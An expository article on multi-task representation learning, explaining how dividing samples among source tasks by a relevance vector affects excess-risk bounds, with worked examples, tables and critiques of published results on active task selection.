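# Choosing source tasks so that a learned representation covers a target task

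## Source tasks, shared representations and the cost of uniform sampling

Multi-task representation learning is a way to learn a task with scarce data by first learning other tasks with plentiful data. A model trains on many source tasks at once and builds a shared representation, which maps raw inputs to a short list of features that every task uses. The target task, the one whose performance matters, then needs only a small set of weights on top of those features. A familiar example is training an image network on the large ImageNet collection, then refitting its last layer for a new purpose. In *Passive and Active Multi-Task Representation Learning*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Chen and Salon (2022) give results for the VOC07 image benchmark, with 20 classes and one to eight labelled examples per class. Accuracy is 5–10% without a pre-trained representation and 50–80% with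 one, compared with 5% for guessing.

The gain depends on the source tasks, which together have to cover the features that the target needs. The number of samples from each task also matters, because data and computing time cost money.

In *Active Multi-Task Representation Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson (2022) used the MNIST-C dataset, which holds handwritten digits under 16 kinds of corruption, such as glass blur or altered brightness. Each pairing of a corruption with a digit makes one yes-or-no task ("is this glass-blurred digit a 2?"), so there are 160 tasks. Whichever task is the target, it has 150 source tasks, which are the ten digits under the other fifteen corruptions. The target had 500 labelled images in the experiments with linear representations and 200 in those with a convolutional network, while the source tasks supplied some 30,000 to 40,000. A linear predictor on the raw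 pixels has 784 weights, too many for 500 images to determine. If 50 features suffice for all the tasks, the target has only 50 weights left to learn, with ten images for each.

### The model and its two training steps

Write d for the number of input coordinates (784 here) and k for the number of features (50). The representation φ turns an input x into k features, and each task t has a head w_t, a list of k weights that turns the features into that task's output:

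y = φ(x)·w_t + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². All tasks have the same φ and differ only in their heads. The source tasks are t = 1, …, T, the target is task 0, and W is the k × T matrix with the source heads as its columns. Most of the theory concerns linear representations, φ(x) = Bᵀx for a d × k matrix B.

Training follows the two-step procedure that Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*. The first step fits the representation and all T source heads jointly to the pooled source data, minimising the total squared error. The second step discards the source heads, freezes the representation, and fits a new head to the n_0 target samples by least squares. We measure success by the excess risk, which is the expected squared gap between the learned predictor and the true one on a fresh target input. It excludes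 the error due to output noise, which no predictor could avoid.

Step one is hard because B and W enter the objective as a product, which makes the problem non-convex. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) still describes its solvability as largely open, even for linear representations. The guarantees below mostly concern the exact minimiser, not how to find it. In *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020), Nilesh Tripuraneni, Chi Jin and Michael Jordan avoid the joint fit by averaging the matrices y²xxᵀ over all source samples and taking the top k eigenvectors as the representation. Their proof relies on standard Gaussian inputs, so it does not cover images.

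### When the source tasks cover the target

Older theory treated tasks as random draws from a population. Du and colleagues recount that, under this assumption alone, the general error bound shrinks like 1/√T + 1/√n_0, so extra samples per source task do not improve it. Some examples show that no better dependence on T is possible without further assumptions. Du and colleagues therefore dropped the random draw and instead required that the source heads together span all k feature directions, which means that W must have full row rank. This condition is called task diversity, and it requires at least k source tasks.

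An example with two features shows why something like it is necessary. Let k = 2 and suppose that every source head has the form (a_t, 0). The source outputs are then a_t·φ₁(x) plus noise. Replacing φ₂ with any other function leaves the best achievable error on every source task unchanged, so step one cannot identify the right φ₂, however many source samples there are. Now let the target head be (0, 1). In the linear case, with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, φ₂(x) = b₂·x for a unit vector b₂ perpendicular to the direction b₁ of the first feature. If step one returns some other unit vector b′ perpendicular to b₁, the excess risk is at least 1 − (b′·b₂)², regardless of the number of target samples. A random b′ in the 783-dimensional space perpendicular to b₁ captures on average 1/783 of the target's signal.

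A good representation exists in this example. Chen and Salon make the same point with inputs of 1,000 binary digits. Each source task is to report one of the first 50 digits, and the target is the sum of the first 100. A representation consisting of the first 100 digits would serve every task, but no source task depends on the last 50 of them. If the target is instead the sum of the first 50 digits, the same source tasks are sufficient.

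The rank of W shows only whether the source tasks cover every direction, but in practice the degree of coverage also matters. Suppose the source heads have unit length and their second coordinate is +0.1 in half the tasks and −0.1 in the other half. W now has rank 2, but φ₂ contributes only a hundredth of the squared weight in each head. The smallest singular value of W reflects this weak coverage, since its square is only T/100. Du and colleagues require this square to be at least some constant times T/k. When the heads have roughly unit length, the k squared singular values add up to about T, so their average is about T/k. The condition therefore requires the squared singular value for the worst-covered direction to be at least a constant fraction of the average.

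If W has full row rank, the source tasks cover every target the representation could serve. For a single known target, as the 50-digit sum shows, it is enough that the target head is some combination of source heads, Wν = w_0. When T exceeds k, many vectors ν solve this equation, and Chen and colleagues take the shortest as the relevance vector. A large |ν_t| means that source task t is relevant to the target. If one source head equals the target head and all the others are perpendicular to it, ν is 1 for that task and 0 for the rest. In the ±0.1 example, the target (0, 1) has entries ν_t = ±10/T, so ‖ν‖₂² = 100/T, while for the target (1, 0) the same source tasks give barely more than 1/T. Chen and Salon note that for heads of unit length, ‖ν‖₂² lies between 1/T and 1/σ_min²(W), where σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value of W. The target (0, 1) reaches the upper bound, and (1, 0) nearly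 reaches the lower one.

### What uniform sampling costs

Uniform sampling draws the same number of samples from every source task, so N samples in total means N/T from each. Chen and colleagues rewrote the guarantee of Du and colleagues for this case in terms of ν. Up to constants and logarithms, the two-step procedure reaches an excess risk of ε² once

N ≥ σ²(kd + kT)·T·‖ν‖₂²/ε² and n_0 ≥ σ²k/ε².

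The argument behind it is short. Let r_t be the part of task t's true predictor that no head on the learned representation can reproduce. Step one fits kd + kT free parameters (kd in the matrix B, k in each of the T heads), and least squares leaves an error of about σ² per parameter, so the sum of n_t‖r_t‖² over the source tasks is at most about σ²(kd + kT). Since w_0 is the combination Σν_t w_t, the target's unreproducible part is the same combination, r_0 = Σν_t r_t. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

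‖r_0‖² ≤ (Σ ν_t²/n_t) · (Σ n_t‖r_t‖²).

With n_t = N/T, the first bracket is T‖ν‖₂²/N. Requiring the product of the two brackets to be at most ε² and solving for N gives the source requirement. The target requirement is the usual number of noisy samples, n_0, needed to estimate k weights. Without a representation, the target would need samples in proportion to d instead of k. In the digit problem, transfer reduces this dimension from 784 to 50, which cuts the number of target samples needed by a factor of nearly sixteen.

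The source requirement scales with σ² and 1/ε², as is usual in regression, so doubling the noise variance or halving the permitted excess risk doubles the number of samples needed. In the digit problem, kd = 39,200 and kT = 7,500, so the representation accounts for most of the parameters. A better fitting method will not reduce the kd term much. *Few-shot Multi-Task Learning of Linear Invariant Features with Meta Subspace Pursuit* (2024) cites a minimax lower bound, due to Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, showing that no method can in general recover the shared subspace with an angular error much below √(kd/N). Squaring this bound gives kd/N again. For tasks that arrive one after another, *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) gives a related sample complexity (the number of samples that suffice for a stated accuracy) of (kT + dk³)/ε²,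 with a higher power of k in the representation term.

That leaves T‖ν‖₂², the price of coverage, and it varies enormously:

| Source heads (unit length) | T‖ν‖₂² |
|---|---|
| All equal to the target head | 1 |
| Spread evenly over the k directions | k |
| ±0.1 along the only direction the target needs | 100 |
| One equal to the target head, the rest perpendicular to it | T |

The last row is Chen and colleagues' extreme case. With 150 source tasks, uniform sampling draws 149 of every 150 samples from tasks that carry no information about the target's direction, so it requires 150 times as many samples as it would if every source matched the target. W can still have full row rank in this case. Diversity in that sense makes the target learnable but puts no useful limit on the number of samples required.

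The stronger condition of Du and colleagues limits the coverage factor T‖ν‖₂². If the smallest squared singular value is of order T/k, then ‖ν‖₂² is at most of order k/T, and the coverage factor is at most of order k. This agrees with their bound for a fixed target. For a target drawn at random, with no favoured direction, they prove a smaller bound on the excess risk, about σ²(kd/N + k/n_0). The fixed-target bound is at most k times larger.

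The source data must cover the target's inputs as well as its head. Source inputs must vary in every direction in which target inputs vary, and the source part of the bound grows in inverse proportion to how much they do. For example, if a pixel is black in all source images, no amount of source data can determine its weight. The proof also needs more than about d samples from each source task. In the digit experiments, d = 784, but 30,000 to 40,000 samples spread evenly over 150 tasks give only 200 to 267 each, so MNIST-C illustrates the set-up but doesn't strictly fall under the theorem. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, reasonably call this requirement counterintuitive, since the purpose of pooling was to need few samples per task. In their analysis, the minimum per task falls towards the order of k as the number of tasks grows, and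 the input distribution can differ between tasks even when the representation is nonlinear.

### Beyond linear representations

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, freed the idea of diversity from linear heads and squared error. For any candidate representation they compare two quantities: the average extra loss on the source tasks after refitting their heads, and the worst extra loss on any target in a chosen class after refitting its head. The source tasks are diverse if, for some constant q > 0, the worst target loss never exceeds the average source loss divided by q, give or take a small slack. A representation that does well on the sources then cannot do very badly on the target. For linear heads and squared loss the definition reduces to the singular-value condition on W. The excess risk in their theorem scales as

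(1/q)·√((C(Φ) + T·C(F))/N) + √(C(F)/n_0),

where C(Φ) measures the complexity of the class of representations and C(F) that of the class of heads. The split is the one from the linear case, with C(Φ) in the place of kd and T·C(F) in the place of kT. Generality costs something: because of the square roots, halving the excess risk takes four times the data instead of twice. Du and colleagues keep the faster rate for nonlinear representations, but only with linear heads and squared loss. Tripuraneni and colleagues work out their bound for logistic regression, for deep networks with linear heads, and for a model in which each head is an increasing curve applied to a single projection of the input. In that last model they can guarantee a q of only 1/T. They assume throughout that all tasks have the same input distribution and that the true representation belongs to the class the learner searches.

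The number of source tasks needed for diversity depends on the source heads. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, showed that this number can be exponential in k when the source heads are one-layer ReLU networks instead of linear maps. Linear source heads avoid this exponential requirement, even if the target's head is a deeper network. Xu and Tewari also showed that one task with many outputs can take the place of many tasks, which helps to explain why pre-training on ImageNet, a single classification problem, works.

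All of these results assume a given list of T source tasks, with equally many samples from each. Chen and Salon object that real pools of tasks can be very large, that processing the data is expensive, and that many of the features in a pool are useless for the target. The Cauchy–Schwarz step does not require equal shares. The sum Σν_t²/n_t depends on how the N samples are divided among the tasks, so a designer who knows ν, or can estimate it during sampling, can choose which source tasks to sample and how many samples to take from each.

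## Dividing the samples when relevance is known

Chen and colleagues showed that the guarantee of Du and colleagues survives when the tasks supply unequal numbers of samples. Up to constants and logarithms, it becomes

excess risk ≤ σ²(kd + kT) · Σ ν_t²/n_t + σ²k/n_0.

How the samples are divided affects only the sum Σν_t²/n_t. Suppose for now that the designer knows ν, so the only decision left is how many samples to draw from each task.

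### Where the sum comes from

Du and colleagues had equal sample sizes, so they could take the common n_t out of the error and bound the rest with the smallest singular value of W. Chen and colleagues keep the sample sizes inside. They multiply each source head by √n_t and divide the matching coefficient by √n_t:

w̃_t = √n_t · w_t and ν̃_t = ν_t/√n_t.

The factors cancel, so Σν̃_t w̃_t still equals the target head w_0. The rescaled heads are in the units step one uses to measure error. Step one minimises the total squared error over all samples, so quadrupling a task's samples affects that total in the same way as doubling the length of its head.

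The Cauchy–Schwarz step from the uniform case then bounds ‖r_0‖², the part of the target that the learned representation misses, by the product of Σn_t‖r_t‖² and ‖ν̃‖². The first factor is the total source error left after step one, and the second equals Σν_t²/n_t.

This helps because the total source error has the same bound, about σ²(kd + kT), however the designer divides the samples. Step one minimises squared error, so the fitted model's squared error is no larger than the true model's, and any gap between the two models must come from fitting noise. Both models have rank k, so the gaps for all T tasks lie in a single subspace of at most 2k dimensions. Within a fixed subspace, the model can fit noise in up to 2k directions per task, which accounts for the kT term. But the subspace chosen in step one depends on the noise, so the bound has to hold for every possible subspace. Proving this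 with a fine grid of subspaces adds the kd term, because the logarithm of the number of grid points is about kd. The sample sizes n_t affect the bound only through their total, which appears inside a logarithm.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Active Multi-Task Representation Learning via Lasso*, prove a lower bound of the same order. For any fitting method, the total source error on some problem is at least of order σ²(k(d − k) + kT).

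Even irrelevant tasks still need somewhat more than d samples each (the sampling floor), because every task's sample covariance has to be close to the true one. The proof also needs step one to minimise the pooled error, in which every sample counts equally. Wang and colleagues print a different objective, which averages each task's error over its own samples. The two objectives agree when all tasks have the same number of samples, but otherwise the argument above covers only the pooled one.

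### Three ways to divide N samples

Under uniform sampling the sum is T‖ν‖₂²/N, as before.

Chen and colleagues draw samples in proportion to ν_t². Ignoring the floor, n_t = Nν_t²/‖ν‖₂², so every task with a nonzero coefficient contributes the same amount, ‖ν‖₂²/N. The sum is therefore ‖ν‖₀‖ν‖₂²/N, where ‖ν‖₀ is the number of those tasks.

Wang and colleagues draw samples in proportion to |ν_t| instead. With ‖ν‖₁ = Σ|ν_t|, task t now contributes |ν_t|·‖ν‖₁/N, and the sum is ‖ν‖₁²/N.

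For a given ν, no division of the samples beats this absolute-value rule. To see why, write |ν_t| as the product of |ν_t|/√n_t and √n_t. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ|ν_t|)² ≤ (Σ ν_t²/n_t) · (Σ n_t) = N · Σ ν_t²/n_t.

The sum is therefore at least ‖ν‖₁²/N for every division, with equality only when n_t is proportional to |ν_t|. Applying the same inequality to |ν_t|·1, over the tasks with nonzero coefficients, shows that ‖ν‖₁² ≤ ‖ν‖₀‖ν‖₂². Since ‖ν‖₀ is at most T, the three rules stand in a fixed order:

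‖ν‖₁² ≤ ‖ν‖₀‖ν‖₂² ≤ T‖ν‖₂².

One more sample from task t lowers the sum by about ν_t²/n_t². If this gain differs between two tasks, moving a sample from the task with the smaller gain to the other lowers the sum. The best division therefore equalises the gains, which again requires n_t to be proportional to |ν_t|. Under the squared rule, the gain is proportional to 1/ν_t², so an extra sample would reduce the sum most if it came from the least relevant of the sampled tasks. The rule therefore gives too many samples to the most relevant ones.

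The squared rule has a further peculiarity. Wang and colleagues consider a whole family of rules in which n_t is proportional to |ν_t|^q. Over the tasks with nonzero coefficients, the sum is then

(Σ|ν_t|^(2−q)) · (Σ|ν_t|^q)/N,

and swapping q with 2 − q leaves it unchanged. The squared rule (q = 2) thus gives exactly the same bound as equal shares among the relevant tasks (q = 0). Its whole advantage over uniform sampling comes from dropping the irrelevant tasks. Weighting the remaining tasks by ν_t² adds nothing.

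### An example with ten tasks

Suppose k = 2, with nine source tasks that have head (1, 0), a tenth that has head (0, 1), and a target that has head (1, 1). The shortest relevance vector has coefficient 1/9 for each of the first nine tasks and 1 for the tenth, so ‖ν‖₂² = 9/81 + 1 = 10/9 and ‖ν‖₁ = 2. Ignoring the floor, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Nine (1, 0) tasks together | The (0, 1) task | N·Σν_t²/n_t |
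|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 90% of samples | 10% | 11.1 |
| Proportional to ν_t² | 10% | 90% | 11.1 |
| Proportional to \|ν_t\| | 50% | 50% | 4 |

The nine tasks are interchangeable, so only their combined number of samples, m₁, and the tenth task's number, m₂, matter. The sum is 1/m₁ + 1/m₂. The target needs both directions equally, so an even split is best. Uniform sampling gives the second direction too few samples because only one task covers it. The squared rule gives the first direction too few because it squares each coefficient of 1/9 separately, even though all nine tasks cover the same direction.

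Here the factors describe the actual error, not just a bound on it. Samples from the nine tasks help estimate only the first feature's direction in input space, and samples from the tenth only the second's. A least-squares estimate of d weights from m samples has a squared error of about σ²d/m, so with m₁ samples from the nine tasks and m₂ from the tenth, the target's error is about σ²d(1/m₁ + 1/m₂). Uniform sampling and the squared rule each need 2.8 times as many samples as the absolute-value rule to reach the same error. This ratio grows with the number of copies of the first task. With 149 copies instead of nine, the factor is 151 for uniform sampling and the squared rule, and still 4 for the absolute-value rule.

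### Small coefficients and the sampling floor

The count ‖ν‖₀ is a crude measure, since a coefficient of one in a billion adds as much to it as a coefficient of one. Chen and colleagues deal with this by setting a threshold. Let τ = ‖ν‖₂/√N, pick any γ between 0 and 1, and let ‖ν‖_{0,γ} be the number of tasks with |ν_t| above √γ·τ. Each of these tasks contributes at most about τ² to the sum. Every other task has ν_t² ≤ γτ², and as the algorithm draws at least one sample from it, it contributes at most γτ². Altogether,

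Σ ν_t²/n_t ≤ τ² · [(1 − γ)‖ν‖_{0,γ} + γT],

up to a constant. Chen and colleagues define s* as the smallest value of the bracket over all γ. With ν known, their rule reaches an excess risk of ε² once N is at least of order σ²(kd + kT)·s*·‖ν‖₂²/ε², with the same number of target samples as before.

The bracket equals ‖ν‖₀ when γ = 0 and T when γ = 1, so s* is at most the smaller of the two. The squared rule is therefore at most a constant factor worse than uniform sampling. With γ = 1/T, all the tasks below the threshold together add at most 1 to the bracket. As Chen and colleagues note, τ is roughly of order ε, so tasks with a relevance far below ε barely affect the result.

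In the extreme case where one source head equals the target head and the rest are perpendicular to it, s* = 1. The squared rule then saves a factor of T over uniform sampling, which is 150 in the digit problem. The absolute-value rule gives the same factor of 1 here, because squaring a coefficient of 1 doesn't change it.

However, the saving holds only for large budgets. Even when ν is known, every task must receive the floor, and 149 irrelevant tasks with 784 samples each use 116,816 samples before the matching task receives any extra. For the absolute-value rule, the optimum with a floor is n_t = max(c|ν_t|, floor), where c is set so that the samples add up to N. Once N is more than twice the total the floor requires, the floor at most doubles the sum. In the digit problem, that means a budget above 235,200 samples, about six to eight times what Chen and colleagues used.

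Wang and colleagues constructed an example to show how much the squared rule can differ from their absolute-value rule. One coefficient is √(1 − 1/(T − 1)), close to 1, and the other T − 1 coefficients are 1/(T − 1), so ‖ν‖₂ = 1 and ‖ν‖₁ is just under 2. The absolute-value rule has a factor just under 4, while the squared rule's factor rises to T as N grows, because every coefficient eventually exceeds the threshold. For T = 150, the ratio of the two factors is almost 38.

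The floor also reduces this contrast. With 150 tasks, a floor of 784 samples per task and a budget of a million samples, the squared rule alone would give each weakly relevant task about 40 samples, but the floor raises this to 784. The squared rule's factor is then 9.7 instead of 150. Its allocation to the weak tasks does not exceed the floor until the budget passes 17.5 million, so at ordinary budgets the floor prevents most of the squared rule's error.

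### Choosing the relevance vector as well

So far ν has been the shortest solution of Wν = w_0, but the bound holds for every solution. Under the absolute-value rule, the sum Σν_t²/n_t equals ‖ν‖₁²/N, so the designer should pick the solution with the smallest ‖ν‖₁. Wang and colleagues prove that, as N grows without limit, this choice and the absolute-value rule jointly minimise the sum over all relevance vectors and all divisions of the samples. Statisticians reach the same allocation through optimal design. With a limited budget, a different solution can be better, because the floor has already supplied samples from every task and a solution that spreads small coefficients over many tasks can use them.

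Some solution with the smallest ‖ν‖₁ uses at most k tasks. Suppose a solution with the smallest ‖ν‖₁ uses more. The heads of those tasks are more than k vectors in a k-dimensional space, so some combination Σz_t w_t of them, with the z_t not all zero, equals zero. Adding a multiple of z to ν therefore does not change Wν. As long as the multiple is small enough that no coefficient changes sign, ‖ν‖₁ changes at a constant rate. That rate must be zero, because otherwise adding or subtracting a little of z would make ‖ν‖₁ smaller than its minimum. So the designer can add or subtract multiples of z, without changing ‖ν‖₁, until one coefficient reaches zero and its task drops out. Repeating this leaves at most k tasks. Wang and colleagues get the result from linear programming, where some optimal solution is at a corner of the feasible region, and a corner here has at most k nonzero coefficients.

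The ten-task example has such a solution. Coefficients of 1 on the tenth task and on any one of the other nine still give ‖ν‖₁ = 2, but use two tasks instead of ten. The original solution, with nine coefficients of 1/9, also minimises ‖ν‖₁, so the result guarantees only that some minimiser uses at most k tasks.

On the two-task solution, the squared rule has a factor of 2 × 2 = 4, the same as the absolute-value rule. It therefore does poorly in the example as much because of the relevance vector as because of the squaring. The shortest solution has a closed form, ν_t = w_tᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹w_0, so tasks with identical heads get identical coefficients. A coefficient is zero only if the task's head is perpendicular to (WWᵀ)⁻¹w_0. With generic heads, every coefficient is nonzero, so the squared rule's one strength, dropping irrelevant tasks, rarely applies except to tasks below the threshold.

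### A claimed worst-case advantage

Wang and colleagues also compare the rules on the hardest possible target, in their Theorem 3.7. The target head has a length of order one, and the smallest singular value of W is σ_min(W). For the absolute-value rule with the minimum-‖ν‖₁ solution, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk is at most of order

σ²(kd·ln(N/T) + kT + ln(1/δ)) · k/(σ_min²(W)·N).

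For uniform sampling and for the squared rule, they state a minimax lower bound of order

σ²·dT/(σ_min²(W)·N).

With samples divided in either way, every fitting method has at least this much error on some problem in the class.

Wang and colleagues assume that d exceeds T, so kd is the larger term in the upper bound. Ignoring logarithms, the upper bound is of order σ²dk²/(σ_min²(W)·N), and the ratio of the lower bound to the upper bound is T/k². They describe a saving of up to T/k, but the two bounds as printed support an advantage only when T exceeds about k². The digit problem with k = 50 would need more than 2,500 source tasks to meet this condition, but it has 150.

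Even this smaller advantage does not follow, because the upper bound is false in general. Its proof relies on the inequality σ_min(W)·‖ν‖₂ ≤ ‖Wν‖₂, which holds for the shortest solution. But when there are more than k source tasks, W maps some nonzero vectors to zero, and a solution with such a component can violate the inequality.

In the smallest counterexample, k = 1 and the target and all T source tasks have head 1. Then σ_min(W) = √T, so the proof would require ‖ν‖₁² ≤ 1/T. But the coefficients of ν must add up to 1, so ‖ν‖₁² ≥ 1. The printed error bound is also implausibly small. All the source tasks are the same regression problem, and N noisy samples cannot in general determine d weights to a squared error much below σ²d/N. When d is much larger than T, the printed bound is about T times smaller than that.

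The gap also invalidates the comparison between the rules. To prove the lower bound, Wang and colleagues construct source tasks whose shortest relevance vector has every coefficient equal to 1. Each source head has the same component along the target head, 1/T of the target's length, so the coefficients of any solution must add up to T, and no solution has a smaller ‖ν‖₁ than the vector of ones. The absolute-value rule applied to that vector is the same as uniform sampling, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed in the problem where uniform sampling and the squared rule need many.

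By Cauchy–Schwarz, the best achievable bound for the absolute-value rule is still no larger than the bounds for the other two rules on any given problem, and the ten-task and nearly sparse examples show that it can be many times smaller. How much smaller depends on the source heads and target, and there is no valid proof here of a general factor such as T/k².

### When each task carries a fixed charge

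Wang and colleagues point out that samples often differ in the time or money they take to collect, which a simple count doesn't reflect. In robotics, a source task may be a physical test environment that takes weeks to set up and then yields samples quickly. A long subscription to one data source may cost less per sample than short subscriptions to several.

Wang and colleagues model the first kind of cost by making samples free up to the floor. Going beyond the floor in a task costs a fixed charge C_fix, plus C_var for each additional sample. If the total number of samples is fixed, the variable cost hardly depends on which tasks supply them. The cheapest plan then uses as few tasks as possible, which corresponds to the solution of Wν = w_0 with the smallest ‖ν‖₀. No efficient method is known for finding that solution in general, so they propose approximating it with the minimum-‖ν‖₁ solution,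 which can be found quickly and needs at most k tasks.

The approximation can select more tasks than necessary, and whether this matters depends on the prices. Suppose the ten-task example also had an eleventh source task with head (0.1, 0.1). The target head is ten times this one, so the new task alone suffices, with ν = 10 and ‖ν‖₁² = 100. The minimum-‖ν‖₁ solution instead uses two of the old tasks, with ‖ν‖₁² = 4. If the required accuracy makes the number of samples 1,000 times ‖ν‖₁², the designer can pay one fixed charge and buy 100,000 samples, or pay two fixed charges and buy 4,000, leaving the free samples aside. The single task needs more samples because its signal is weak. It is cheaper only if the fixed charge exceeds the price of 96,000 samples.

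Wang and colleagues extend the analysis to price schedules in which each further sample from a source costs no more than the one before. Let f_t(n) be the total cost of n samples from task t, and let f_t′(n) be the cost of the next one. Where a task receives samples beyond its initial ones, the optimum makes

n_t · √f_t′(n_t) proportional to |ν_t|.

If every sample has the same price, this condition gives the absolute-value rule again. If prices are constant but differ between tasks, n_t is proportional to |ν_t| divided by the square root of the price, so a source that costs four times as much per sample as an equally relevant one supplies half as many samples. If the price of the next sample falls like 1/n, n_t is proportional to ν_t², so the squared rule is right for data with a steep enough volume discount. Falling prices favour taking samples from fewer tasks, and Wang and colleagues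 conclude that the best plan draws additional samples from at most k tasks, provided that prices don't fall too fast. They add that finding this plan exactly may be NP-hard, as it is for many problems with fixed charges.

The jump model fits the robotics example poorly. A laboratory pays for an environment before it collects the first sample, but under the model the first d or so samples from every task are free. A designer who follows the algorithm would have to build all T environments to collect the minimum number of samples from each, and would save money only on later sampling. The model suits cases in which small samples from every source already exist, such as free trials of commercial datasets, and what costs money is expanding a few of them.

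Wang and colleagues tested selection under this kind of restriction on the corrupted digits, using a convolutional network with k = 10 features. After an initial round of sampling from all 150 source tasks, the learner could continue with only ten. Because the true ν was unknown, the algorithm estimated it from the initial round. They compared the algorithm with a baseline that picked ten tasks at random.

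Selection by relevance raised average accuracy across the 160 targets by 2.2 percentage points over the baseline's 94.3%, and matched or beat the baseline on 149 of them. The gain removes more than a third of the baseline's errors, on tasks where answering "no" to every image scores about 90%. A random choice of tasks is a weak baseline, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether the ten tasks with the largest coefficients in the shortest relevance vector would have done as well.

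## Estimating relevance while sampling

Both allocation rules require the relevance vector ν, which in practice is unknown before training. Since ν solves Wν = w_0, computing it requires the heads, which can't be found without the representation. Learning the representation requires source data, but the designer needs ν to decide which source data to collect.

To break this circle, the algorithms of Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues draw some samples from every task, estimate ν from the fitted model, and use the estimate to direct later sampling. A rough estimate is good enough, because the division of the samples affects the error bound only through Σν_t²/n_t. If every task receives at least a quarter of its ideal number of samples, the sum is at most four times its ideal value. The dangerous mistake is to estimate a near-zero coefficient for a relevant task. That task would then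 receive almost no further samples, so its head would stay badly estimated and the mistake would not be corrected.

### Repeated rounds with a growing floor

Chen and colleagues' algorithm runs in rounds, which they call epochs. Epoch i has a tolerance ε_i = 2^−i, and the algorithm starts from the guess that every coefficient of ν is 1/T. Each epoch has three steps:

1. Draw n_t = max(β·ν̂_t²/ε_i², β/ε_i) fresh samples from each source task, where ν̂ is the current estimate of ν and β is a large constant.
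2. Fit the representation and all the source heads jointly to those samples, then fit the target head to the target samples.
3. Compute a new ν̂, the shortest vector that satisfies Ŵν̂ = ŵ_0 for the fitted heads.

In step 1, β·ν̂_t²/ε_i² is the number of samples the squared rule gives task t, and β/ε_i is the sampling floor. A task gets more than the floor only if |ν̂_t| exceeds √ε_i. No task does in the first epoch, so the algorithm starts by drawing 2β samples from each task. After that, the floor doubles with each epoch, while the squared rule's number quadruples if ν̂_t stays the same.

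Sampling therefore shifts towards the relevant tasks only gradually. Suppose there are 150 source tasks, one with the same head as the target and the rest with heads perpendicular to it, and that ν̂ is exactly right after the first epoch.

| Epoch | Samples from the matching task | Samples from each other task | Matching task's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2β | 2β | 0.7% |
| 2 | 16β | 4β | 2.6% |
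| 5 | 1,024β | 32β | 18% |
| 8 | 65,536β | 256β | 63% |
| 10 | 1,048,576β | 1,024β | 87% |

The matching task supplies most of the data only from the eighth epoch on. The version of the algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse discards each epoch's samples before the next one. This at most doubles the total number of samples needed, because the number drawn per epoch grows so fast.

Step 3 is possible even though training cannot identify the heads on their own. Rotating the features and all the heads together leaves every prediction unchanged. But the rotation affects the target head in the same way as the source heads, so Wν = w_0 keeps the same solutions. Chen and colleagues therefore track only the product BW in their proof, since no such rotation changes it.

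### Why the floor is of order 1/ε_i

Suppose every task has m samples so far, and treat d, k and T as constants. Noise in the fitted heads causes an error of order 1/√m in each estimated coefficient, so a task whose true coefficient is about 1/√m can look irrelevant. If the algorithm leaves that task at m samples, it adds ν_t²/m to the sum, which is about 1/m². A relevant task sampled by the squared rule adds about ε_i². Once m is of order 1/ε_i, a misjudged task therefore adds no more to the sum than a correctly sampled one.

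In theory, estimating ν can take relatively few samples, because learning from a relevant task takes about 1/ε_i² samples, while checking that a task is nearly irrelevant takes only about 1/ε_i. The algorithm can still misjudge a task, but only one with little relevance at the current tolerance. Because the minimum number of samples per task keeps growing, a later epoch has enough data to raise the estimate.

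Chen and colleagues bound the next estimate in a lemma. If |ν_t| is at least σ√ε_i, the estimate lies between |ν_t|/16 and 4|ν_t|. If |ν_t| is smaller, the estimate is at most 4√ε_i. Under the squared rule, underestimating a coefficient by a factor of 16 leads to 256 times too few samples, and the theorem absorbs this factor into its constant.

The floor also protects the estimates of the other tasks. The formula for the shortest solution contains the inverse of WWᵀ, which depends on all the source heads, so one badly estimated head distorts every coefficient. In the proof, the total squared error of the fitted source predictors is at most about σ²(kd + kT) divided by the smallest n_t, so the bound is too loose to be useful if even one task has very few samples.

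Let R be the length of the longest head and σ_low a lower bound on σ_min(W) that the designer has to supply. Up to constants and logarithms, the algorithm reaches an excess risk of ε² once

N ≥ σ²(kd + kT)·s*·‖ν‖₂²/ε² + (Tk²dR·√s*/σ_low³)·σ/ε.

The 1/ε² term is the requirement when ν is known, and the 1/ε term comes from the floor. The target needs about σ²k/ε² samples, as before, plus a number of order 1/ε. It needs the extra samples because ŵ_0 is also a noisy estimate, and source data can't reduce that noise.

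### One exploration phase and a Lasso

Wang and colleagues use two phases instead of many epochs. In the exploration phase, their algorithm draws the same number of samples, m, from every source task and fits the model. It then estimates ν with the Lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. The Lasso chooses the ν that minimises

½‖ŵ_0 − Ŵν‖₂² + λ‖ν‖₁.

The penalty favours a small ‖ν‖₁, as the absolute-value rule requires, and sets many coefficients exactly to zero. It also lets Ŵν differ a little from ŵ_0, which makes sense when both are noisy. In the sampling phase, the algorithm brings each task's total sample count to the larger of m and a number proportional to |ν̂_t|, then refits the whole model.

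The solution with the smallest ‖ν‖₁ has no closed form, so the proof cannot compare two formulas as Chen and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues rely instead on a standard result about the Lasso. If λ is large enough relative to the noise in the fitted heads, the total absolute error ‖ν̂ − ν‖₁ is at most a multiple of λ. They choose m so that this error is no larger than ‖ν‖₁ itself. Their theorem then gives a source requirement of order

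σ²(kd + kT)·‖ν‖₁²/ε² + a constant that does not depend on ε.

Dividing ε by ten makes Chen and colleagues' extra term ten times larger but does not change Wang and colleagues' extra term. Wang and colleagues present this difference as an advantage of the Lasso.

### A fixed floor fails for some targets

The constant term cannot be right in general. Suppose k = T = 2, the source heads are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target head is (1, η) for a small positive η. If exploration estimates the heads almost perfectly, the Lasso splits into a separate problem for each coefficient and returns ν̂ = (1 − λ, 0) whenever η is below λ. The (0, 1) task then never gets more than its m exploration samples, no matter how large the budget for the sampling phase is.

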